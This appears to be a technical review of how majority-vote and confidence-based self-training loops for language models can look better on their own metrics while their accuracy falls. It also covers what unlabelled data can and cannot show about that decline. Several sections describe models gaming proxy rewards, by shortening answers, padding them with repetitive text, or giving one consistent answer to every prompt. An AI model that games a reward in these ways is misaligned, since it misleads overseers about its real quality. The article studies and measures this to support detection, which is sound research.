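# Detecting silent degradation in self-training loops without ground-truth labels

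## What a self-training loop is and what it does without

A self-training loop is a way of improving a machine-learning model without an answer key. The model answers a batch of questions, a rule based only on the model's outputs determines which answers count as good, and training makes those answers more likely. The updated model then starts the next round. Most current work uses the method to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, especially in mathematics, where a program can easily check whether two final answers match.

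A self-training loop runs without *ground-truth labels*, which are correct answers from a source that does not depend on the model. Checking that two answers match does not show that either is true, so a model's answers can become more consistent while more of them are wrong. This is *silent degradation*, and anyone who runs such a loop has to detect it without labels, since the lack of labels was the reason for using the loop.

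### One round on one question

How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. A common mistake is to count those 6 numbers twice and answer 52.

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so eight solutions to the same question can end in different answers. Suppose five end in 46, two in 52 and one in 47. The training program uses the most common answer, 46, as the *pseudo-label*, the answer that the loop treats as correct. The five solutions that end in 46 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The *agreement rate*, the share of solutions that end in the most common answer, is 5/8, or 62.5%.

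The rewards are then used to update the model. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one and divides by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each majority solution gets a weight of about +0.77 and each of the others about −1.29. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the positively weighted solutions more probable and the negatively weighted ones less so. If all eight solutions agreed, every weight would be zero and the question would provide no training signal. The program does this for a batch of questions, samples new solutions from the updated model, and repeats. A copy of the model saved during training is called a *checkpoint*.

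Swapping two of the counts, so that five samples end in 52, two in 46 and one in 47, makes the pseudo-label 52. None of the loop's scores changes. The agreement rate is still 62.5% and the weights are still +0.77 and −1.29, but the update now pushes the model towards solutions that don't account for the overlap.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this procedure that samples 64 solutions per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. It also found that wrong pseudo-labels can do less harm than expected. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answer would have produced. This happened because the model's errors were scattered, with its most common answer making up only 16.6% of its samples. Most samples were wrong but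 also differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly got 0. In the example with 52, the answers vary little, and only the single 47 gets the correct reward. Relying on disagreement among wrong answers is worrying because the procedure trains the model towards agreement.

If the model favours a wrong answer, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to return that answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into a part due to random sampling, which shrinks exponentially as samples increase, and a part due to the model's preference, which does not shrink. For a question with two possible answers, if each sample is right with probability at most 1/2 − γ, a vote among *m* samples is wrong with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²). If each sample has a 40% chance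 of being right (γ = 0.1), the probability that the vote is wrong is at least 72% for 65 samples and 98% for 201.

### How the variants choose what to learn from

The oldest language-model version selects its training data by vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a 540-billion-parameter model write several reasoned solutions to each unlabelled question, then trained it on the solutions that reached the most common answer, as if they were correct. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. *TTRL* instead rewards the model for agreeing with the most common answer, and it repeats the vote during training, so these pseudo-labels change as the model does.

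Other methods reward the model's confidence instead of using a vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are, on average, from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about the next token. Neither method needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so both work on a wider range of tasks. It is less clear whether the gains last. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines this for self-certainty and proposes using the signal more selectively, although all its rewards still come from the model's own distributions.

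A model can also write the questions. In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, and the writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This adds a new source of error, because a badly posed question may have no correct answer, but its sampled answers will still have a majority. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions whose sampled answers have an agreement between 0.3 and 0.8, and in round five under 28% of those were valid, so the filter was favoring invalid questions.

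Some systems that set their own tasks have an outside check. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model invent coding tasks and runs the code to determine what is correct. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) has a similar check for questions about video, so majority voting could be compared against it. Voting would have chosen a wrong label in 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight sampled answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers agreed on a wrong option, so a filter for high agreement would have kept those groups.

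In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Formal proof checkers come first, then the results of running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence and consistency. They report, as a qualitative pattern, that demonstrated improvement follows the same order. Loops without labels or outside checks rely on the lowest-ranked signals, the model's own confidence and consistency.

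### Why people use them anyway

The most obvious reason to train without ground-truth labels is cost, since somebody has to write or check each one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gets more expensive as models' solutions grow longer, and that human judges may need a model's help to find errors near the limit of expert knowledge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) considers future problems whose answers nobody knows, so nobody could supply labels for them at any cost.

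The other reason is that the loops often work, at least for a while. *TTRL* raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, which may be noise. Shafayat and colleagues matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers on two of their three training sets. On the third, accuracy rose and then fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising.

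Self-training is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in its input. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder showed that when it uses its own output in place of the teacher, it does not converge to that optimum, though it performs almost as well in any practical case. Thirty years later, David Yarowsky applied an iterative version to word senses, such as whether "plant" means a factory or a living thing, and achieved above 96% accuracy using unannotated text. His algorithm relied on two regularities of English: a word tends to keep one sense within a document, and one sense beside a given neighbouring word. Both hold regardless of the classifier's output, so they gave the procedure some information that did not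 depend on its own labels.

In image classification, self-training became known as pseudo-labelling, and its typical error as *confirmation bias*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network trained naively on its own predictions overfits to the wrong ones. It helped to train on blends of pairs of images and to guarantee a minimum number of images with ground-truth labels in every training batch, but a loop without such labels can use only the first remedy.

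### True accuracy and the loop's own scores

*True accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right against ground-truth labels. Because a language model's answers vary between tries, researchers specify how many tries they allow. *Pass@1* is the chance of being right in one try. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging over several tries, so a question that the model solves in 6 of 16 tries contributes 37.5%. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question on any try, and another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@16 of almost 100%, while the second stays at 50%.

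A *held-out set* contains questions that the loop never trains on. Scores on this set show whether a gain extends beyond the questions it trained on. *TTRL* trains on the benchmark questions without their answers, so its headline scores measure adaptation to those questions. *TTRL* tests transfer separately by training on one benchmark and scoring the model on others.

An *internal metric* is any score computed from the model's own outputs, such as the agreement rate, the average reward in a majority-vote loop, self-certainty or entropy. Researchers who study these loops usually have labels, which they withhold from training and use to plot true accuracy next to the internal metrics. Someone running a loop on unlabelled problems sees only the internal metrics. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small labelled set to decide when to stop. Where people can judge the answers, a human audit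 is the obvious option.

### Silent degradation and its neighbours

Silent degradation is a fall in true quality during which the loop's internal metrics hold steady or rise. Whether a decline counts as silent therefore depends on which metrics are monitored. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tracked four metrics, including entropy and the variety of the generated text. Held-out accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined, while all four metrics fluctuated without indicating the decline.

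A visible crash is easier to detect than silent degradation. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five internal rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers ever shorter, because each extra token multiplies that probability by another number below one. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive padding. A plot of answer length or ten minutes of reading would reveal either problem. Rewarding agreement or self-certainty degraded the model gradually, with less obvious signs. A silent decline can still end in a visible crash. Late in their run, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model produced near-random text followed by the same answer to almost any question.

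On a plateau, quality levels off. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions they generate, reports little or no gain after the second iteration. But a flat average can hide losses. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a majority-vote loop's accuracy on one problem set fell only from 60.5% to 59.0% between rounds two and three, while the number of problems corrupted since the start rose from 59 to 88.

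Forgetting is a drop in performance on material outside the loop's current training. For example, a loop that trains a model on mathematics can make it worse at translation, though its mathematics scores may still be accurate. Wang and colleagues add a cache to their training method to limit forgetting during long adaptation.

The term *silent collapse* describes a stage before silent degradation. In silent degradation, the true score is already falling, but nobody can see it. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, uses the term for an internal narrowing that begins while validation scores on real data still look fine. When GPT-2, a small language model, was trained repeatedly on its own text, its entropy on a fixed set of examples fell from 3.48 to 2.64 in two generations, while its perplexity (its error in predicting real text, where lower is better) improved from 30.9 to 23.0. By generation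 ten, perplexity had reached 208.

That experiment belongs to the literature on *model collapse*, the damage that builds up when models train on generated text with little or no selection. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that the tails of the original distribution disappear, starting with the rarest content. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, repeated the exercise with the OLMo-2 language models and found that naive recursive training improved neither perplexity nor task performance at any model size. They attribute the successes that others report to intelligence that human designers put into the pipelines. A self-training loop does select its training data, so it can improve for a time, but its selection rule is only as good as the model's existing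 preferences. It typically does damage by making the model more confident in a wrong answer, which can leave rare content intact.

The signals that might reveal such a decline are fresh human audits, output entropy and diversity, calibration, consistency checks on transformed questions, disagreement with independent models, changes in the model's internal representations, and statistical tests for drift.

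## Why a loop's own scores rise while its answers get worse

A majority-vote reward encourages agreement, so training should raise agreement on every question, including those where the most common answer is wrong. He et al. proved that, under two assumptions, the probability of a question's initial majority answer tends to 1. In this process, called *sharpening*, training strengthens the preferences a model already has, whether right or wrong. Sharpening explains why the loop's scores rise, but not how far accuracy on new problems can fall, which seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on.

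### The sharpening theorem

The theorem starts from a common training objective: maximise the expected reward, minus β times the distance from a reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A small β means a weak penalty for moving away. This objective has a known solution. If the reference model writes solution *y* with probability π(*y*) and the solution earns reward *r*(*y*), the best new probability is

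π(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since majority solutions earn 1 and the rest 0, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every majority solution by exp(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. If the majority answer had total probability *p*, its new probability is

*p* · exp(1/β) / (*p* · exp(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

The update is simpler in terms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which it multiplies by exp(1/β). After *k* rounds the odds have grown by a factor of exp(*k*/β), so *p* approaches 1 and the probability of every other answer approaches 0, whether or not the majority answer is correct.

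The first assumption is that the majority answer stays the same in every round. The second is that each update makes real progress, even though an actual training step goes only part of the way to the ideal one. To check both assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers stayed the same, and their probabilities rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

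The first assumption is less safe with fewer samples. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and scattered other answers 25% of the time. The right answer wins a vote among 1,024 samples about 3% of the time, but it wins about 43% of the time with eight samples, the number used in the main experiments. Luck in the early rounds can therefore decide which answer takes over.

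The theorem also takes the current model as the reference in each round, so the factors accumulate. With a penalty for distance from the *original* model, the ideal factor could apply only once. In practice this makes little difference because β is tiny. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, which makes the factor exp(1000), so the size of the training steps limits the pace far more than the penalty does.

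### One hundred questions under sharpening

In a gentler example, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. On the question above, the wrong answer rises from 40% to 57% in one round, and the right answer falls from 35% to 25%. After five rounds, the agreement rate is about 96% and the right answer is down to about 3%.

Now take 100 questions. Forty are like that one, and on the other sixty the right answer is the majority, at 55%.

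| Round | Right answers, 40 questions with a wrong majority | Right answers, 60 questions with a right majority | Mean accuracy | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 55% | 47% | 49% |
| 1 | 25% | 71% | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 16% | 83% | 56% | 79% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 58% | 88% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 59% | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% | 60% | 97% |

Mean accuracy climbs towards 60%, the share of questions on which the majority was right to begin with, while the model locks in an error on 40 questions. In effect, the loop trains the model to get in one try what it could previously get by voting, which is a useful but limited gain. Sharpening would lower the mean only on a set where voting did worse than a single try. Even there, it would leave correct majorities correct, so it can't reduce accuracy from 60% to zero.

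Experiments on single problems are mostly consistent with this account. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding low entropy instead of agreement. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while training three models by majority vote. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems throughout training. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse on 21.6% that they could solve at first. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The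 Llama model's average score on that benchmark still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Its gains on other problems must therefore have outweighed its losses, so the count of degraded problems alone overstates the damage.

One of their findings doesn't fit the theorem. On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. Under a stable majority, a correct answer that wins at the start should keep winning. Close votes or training on other problems could explain some of these reversals.

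Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win the majority vote, the *extinction window*. They track it by the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. This share rises early, then drops as votes settle, and it drops before accuracy visibly does. Measuring it requires no labels, but votes also settle when the model converges on the right answer, so a drop shows only that the window is closing, not which answer won. Even so, using this measure to trigger a training method that reduces updates on suspect problems cut the Llama model's share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%.

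### Rising reward and falling accuracy

With longer training on more problems, average accuracy falls too. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three held-out mathematics competitions. At first it matched or beat the same model trained with true answers. Later, its held-out accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. *Reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match what the true answers would have given, also fell.

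Training eventually degraded at nearly every setting tried for the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Even with the choices that had made training most stable combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues had found this pattern a year earlier with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems. Held-out accuracy roughly doubled, peaked between steps 400 and 600, and then fell. The self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the time of the drop, so neither gave much warning. When the reward came from true answers instead, accuracy kept improving slowly past that point. Because only the source of the reward differed, this is good evidence that the false reward contributed to the fall.

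One explanation is that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every prompt, which may be easier to learn than mathematics. If so, keeping the labels from changing as the model trains should help. In one experiment, training against majority answers computed once, from the starting model, performed comparably to training with updated labels and was much more stable.

An extreme test by He and colleagues complicates this. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three held-out competitions fell to zero. They present this as confirming the theorem's end point, which it does for the reward. But the theorem is about the trained questions, and under it a correct majority answer can stay correct, so it doesn't predict zero accuracy on other problems.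 Reusing the same few solutions for so many updates is also far harsher than training on fresh solutions against fixed labels.

### Short answers and repeated text

Rewards computed from token probabilities can fail in ways that have little to do with which answer the model prefers. He and colleagues compared five rewards and found both shrinking answers and repetitive padding. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer strongly favours short answers. If each token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer has probability 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so a model can increase its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

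Averaging entropy over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 100 repeated tokens that it can predict almost perfectly. The average falls to about 0.25, but the mathematics is no better.

He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably fix the bias towards short answers. However, that average is the formula for one of the two entropy rewards they tested, so the fix would replace the bias with that reward's fault.

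Majority voting uses only the final answer, so neither trick works on it. Both majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly, but neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

### Small and large training sets

Collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training was stable on subsets of 128 or fewer, but on subsets of 512 or more it ended with rising reward and falling correctness. In three repetitions with different random seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

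Repetition can't be the cause, because the runs with the most repetition were the safe ones. In 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems sees each one 600 times, while a model trained on 16,384 problems sees each one only about once.

A model can learn wrong labels on its training problems without getting worse at others. In one run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had a fairly large share of the votes. After 100 steps, the pseudo-labels were wrong on all 32 and the vote reward was still climbing. Accuracy on two held-out competitions still improved, perhaps because sharpening carried over to problems where the model already preferred the right answer.

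Shafayat et al. suggest that small training sets are safe because the model soon stops learning from them. On a set such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's repeated answers to each problem soon all match, which leaves no training signal. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ. A second explanation, proposed by He et al., is that small sets cause only local changes to the model. They found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on 32 did. Neither explanation accounts for why a model would end up giving the same answer to unrelated problems.

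### A direction that all the problems share

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the rising scores and worsening answers to the model's use of the same parameters for every problem. Some changes to those parameters move all the answers the same way, such as toward shorter answers or a particular number. With *N* training problems, a change that affects only one problem receives 1/*N* of the training signal, while a change that moves all the answers the same way receives signal from every problem.

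In Ding's simplest model, every question has two possible answers, + and −, and half of the questions lean each way. If the model gives + with probability *p* and takes a vote among three samples, the average push towards + is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

which is negative when the model prefers −. Suppose one question has + at 62% and another has − at 62%. Their pushes on the shared direction are +0.057 and −0.057, which cancel. Then sampling noise shifts both questions slightly towards +, so that the first has + at 65% and the second has − at only 59%. The pushes become +0.068 and −0.044. The net push is now towards +, so a small accidental shift grows.

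For confident models, the same shift dies out. If the two questions start at 90%, it moves them to 91% and 89%. The pushes are then +0.067 and −0.076, so the net push is back towards balance. Shared shifts grow below 79% and shrink above it.

This sets up a race. Each question's own sharpening eventually makes it confident enough to resist, but that takes time proportional to *N*, while the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*. With enough problems, the shift has time to overturn the answers of every question that leaned the other way. In simulations this happened once

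λ² · *N* · ln(*F*\*/*F*₀)

exceeded about 2.6. Here λ is the strength of the shared direction, *F*₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and *F*\* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push. For λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the formula gives a critical number of about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. The resemblance to the threshold for language models means nothing, because λ = 0.1 was a choice made for the simulation. Above the critical number, the simulated reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance when there are two answers. Sharpening alone would have left it near 80%.

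The best evidence that this can happen in a neural network comes from an experiment by Ding. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A modified version had to reverse its answer whenever the two halves were swapped, which cancels any push towards one answer on all inputs. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back in, and with a large enough bias nearly every run failed. In the ordinary network, collapse became more common with more training problems and a less confident starting model.

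The theory is much worse at predicting which runs will fail. Forecasts from the starting network ranked the risks well, but they matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where, according to the theory, a shared shift could hardly grow, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding attributes some errors in other settings, but not these, to changes in the coupling between problems during training. Ding also didn't test a pretrained language model.

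In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and its answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter. A shared direction would produce this pattern, but they didn't remove the direction to see whether the effect went away. The explanation is plausible for language models but so far unproven.

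If this explanation is right, less confident starting models should collapse sooner, and He and colleagues found that they do. Reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A version of the Qwen model with further training on reasoning started with lower entropy, and its reward accuracy stayed above 80%. He and colleagues propose using the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers, since this test takes little compute. They describe the test as label-free, but it requires labels because reward accuracy compares the loop's rewards with the true ones.

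Watching for the same answer on many problems would catch the simplest form of this collapse, but not every form. When Ding added a bonus for a balanced mix of answers, the small Transformer's answers stayed balanced and its accuracy still fell to chance. The network had settled on a different rule unrelated to the task.

### Keeping other answers alive

Since sharpening drives out minority answers, an obvious remedy is to encourage exploration by adding a term to the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong this term has to be for a single question. The only stable outcome is collapse onto one answer when the term is weak, and a spread over many when it is strong. In between, either outcome can last, and the starting distribution determines which.

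When a question has *n* possible answers, the reward is for agreement between samples, and the penalty pulls the model towards the uniform distribution, the two boundaries are 1/*n* and *n*/(4(*n* − 1)). With ten answers, they are 0.10 and about 0.28. As a rough comparison, the KL coefficient of 0.001 used in *TTRL* is far below the lower boundaries for its majority reward. This may partly explain why tuning the penalty delayed collapse in other experiments but did not prevent it.

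Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so on a single question it can't make a right answer more likely than a wrong majority answer. But it can keep the right answer among the samples, where a better judge might find it.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without exploration, between 66% and 79% of the problems that were undecided at the start collapsed onto one answer by step 200. A bonus for rare answers cut this to under 2%. With the bonus, at least one of 32 solutions was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% without it. But single-try accuracy was 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it, so the bonus removed most of the gain from training. The bonus also had to be added to the reward before the algorithm divided by the standard deviation,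 because adding it afterwards had almost no effect on collapse.

A separate model then chose the best of 32 solutions to each problem. Accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% for the model before any training. On this deliberately difficult set, the loop improved the model's typical answer but lowered the accuracy a good judge could reach by choosing among its samples.

### Declines with a true reward

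The early gains are large. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, plain majority-vote training raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 17.3% to 24.1% for the Llama model, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. Some of this may come from the model learning the expected answer format, but a loop that stops in time can clearly improve a model.

A decline can also have causes other than a false reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with a grader that ran the code, so the rewards reflected whether each program worked. In a single run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200. Scores in shorter runs with several random seeds also rose and then fell, typically ending about 17 points below their peak. Group relative policy optimization raised the final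 scores but left this drop about as large. KL penalties didn't prevent the drop either. Lin suggests that continued training narrows the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn reward.

The measurements are noisy, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. The checkpoint from step 150, which Lin classes as collapsed, scored 41% at the start of a follow-up run before falling to zero. A model that had lost the ability to write working code would not have scored 41%, so some of the variation must come from differences between batches of problems.

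In other experiments, accurate rewards did protect the model. Rewards based on true answers prevented the fall in Shafayat and colleagues' mathematics runs. *Mind the Gap* (2024) compared sources of feedback for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on school math problems. The variety of the model's useful answers held up over repeated rounds with true labels but shrank when a 72-billion-parameter model was the judge, because the smaller model concentrated on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

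A true reward makes a decline visible even when it doesn't prevent it. In the programming runs, the reward fell along with accuracy, so anyone watching the training curve would have known to stop. A majority-vote reward would have kept rising as long as the model's answers agreed with each other.

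## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about accuracy

Suppose a company uses a self-training loop to teach a model to read the dates on a supplier's invoices. A date such as 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and at first the model answers April 55% of the time. The majority vote therefore picks April, and after a few rounds the model always answers April. Accuracy has risen from 55% to 100% if the supplier writes the day first, but fallen from 45% to 0% if the supplier writes the month first. The agreement rate, the entropy and the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) are the same in both cases, because nothing in the loop depends on what the supplier meant.

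### The two-worlds argument

A label-free monitor, meaning any program that tracks a loop without ground-truth labels, uses only the questions, the model's answers and the model's internals. Two possible worlds can match in all of these and still differ in which answers are right. Because the same calculation on the same data gives the same result, the monitor gives the same reading in both worlds. If accuracy differs between them, the reading is wrong in at least one.

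Other evidence may rule out one of the worlds, but it can depend on an assumption about the supplier. For example, if the supplier uses one format throughout, an invoice dated 25/04 would show that the supplier writes the day first. The ambiguous invoices can't confirm that the format is consistent.

Mathematics seems to be a harder case for the argument, because a question determines its own answer. For example, exactly 46 positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and that number could not have been different. But a monitor could use this fact only by working out the answer more reliably than the model does, which would make the monitor a source of ground-truth labels.

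### The impossibility result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a limit on estimating the accuracy of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They consider someone who has complete knowledge of some old labelled data and of how often each new input occurs, but has no labels for the new inputs. Without further assumptions, this person can work out any given classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if that information already determines how likely each label is for each new input.

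The proof constructs a counterexample from two sets of label probabilities that both fit the data. A classifier that always predicts the label that is less likely under the first set than under the second has a higher error under the first. Because the data are identical in both cases, no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change.

Different assumptions about what has changed can lead to opposite conclusions about a spam filter's accuracy. Suppose half of all messages are spam, 70% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail contain a link, and the filter marks every message with a link as spam. Its error rate is 20%. Later, the share of messages with links rises from 40% to 58%. If spam has become more common but looks the same as before (*label shift*), spam now makes up 80% of messages, and the error rate is 26%. If links have become more common but are as strong a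 sign of spam as before (*covariate shift*), the error rate is about 18%. The unlabelled messages don't show whether the filter has become worse or better.

The result applies to a self-training loop if we treat the monitor's readings for each answer, such as agreement and confidence, as the inputs and whether the answer is right as the label. An audit before training shows how the readings relate to correctness at that point. Unlabelled data from round five show the new readings, but not whether they still relate to correctness in the same way.

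In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied models that return a set of plausible labels instead of one, where the set should include the true label with, say, 90% probability for every class. They constructed two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new inputs, but in which one class needs a different cut-off. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs can't show which world is real, so a method without new labels can meet the target in both only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them.

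These are worst-case results, and cut-offs from old data sometimes work. With a 90% target, one action-recognition model's prediction sets included the true label 88% of the time on new people, but only 49% of the time on recordings from another dataset. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old cut-offs alone to predict which of their tests would go well.

### What contradictions prove

Some conclusions about accuracy need no assumption about the model. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and when asked whether it is larger, at least one answer is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general rule that if the true answers to some questions must satisfy a known relation (a *metamorphic relation*) and the model's answers violate it, at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though the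 check doesn't show which.

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of opposite claims and contradicts itself on 12 of them. At least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its error rate on these claims is at least 6%. In general, a contradiction rate of *d* implies an error rate of at least *d*/2. This bound requires that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

There is no matching upper bound, because a model that is wrong about both claims in a pair doesn't contradict itself. The model could be wrong in this way on all 88 other pairs, so its error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

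A model's error rate can rise while its contradiction rate falls. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of claims. It is right about both claims in 80 pairs and wrong about both in 8. In the other 12 it contradicts itself and is right about only one claim, so its overall error rate is 14%. Further training then makes it consistent on 10 of the 12 contradictory pairs, which lowers its contradiction rate from 12% to 2%. Its error rate falls to 9% if it settles on the right answers in those 10 pairs, but rises to 19% if it settles on the wrong ones.

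Repeated samples give a similar bound. If a question has one right answer, the share of samples that are right can't exceed the share that give the most common answer (the agreement rate), so the error rate is at least one minus the agreement rate. In the earlier example of 100 questions under sharpening, this minimum falls from 51% to 3% in five rounds, while the true error rate falls only from 53% to 40%, so a bound that was almost exact before training becomes almost useless. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a real loop that may have followed this pattern. Majority-vote training collapsed, apparently because the model learned to give a wrong but consistent final answer, while the reasoning before it stayed largely orderly.

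Adding a second model extends the method to shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. Two models that both accept both claims must share an error. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37%. Contradictions alone could prove a share of only 2% to 11%.

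Gorbett and colleagues also proved that no label-free method can improve on this minimum without further assumptions. If both models accept the same claim and reject its opposite, they are either both right or both wrong, and the data are the same either way.

Shared errors remained a problem even with access to the models' internals. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict truth from the models' activations. These made fewer shared errors because they were more accurate, but contradictions still exposed only some of the remaining errors. They also trained detectors to find the shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector that used both models' activations scored 0.82 on familiar datasets, but scores dropped to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar ones. Activations contain information about correctness, but learning to use it required labels,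 and what the detectors learned transferred poorly.

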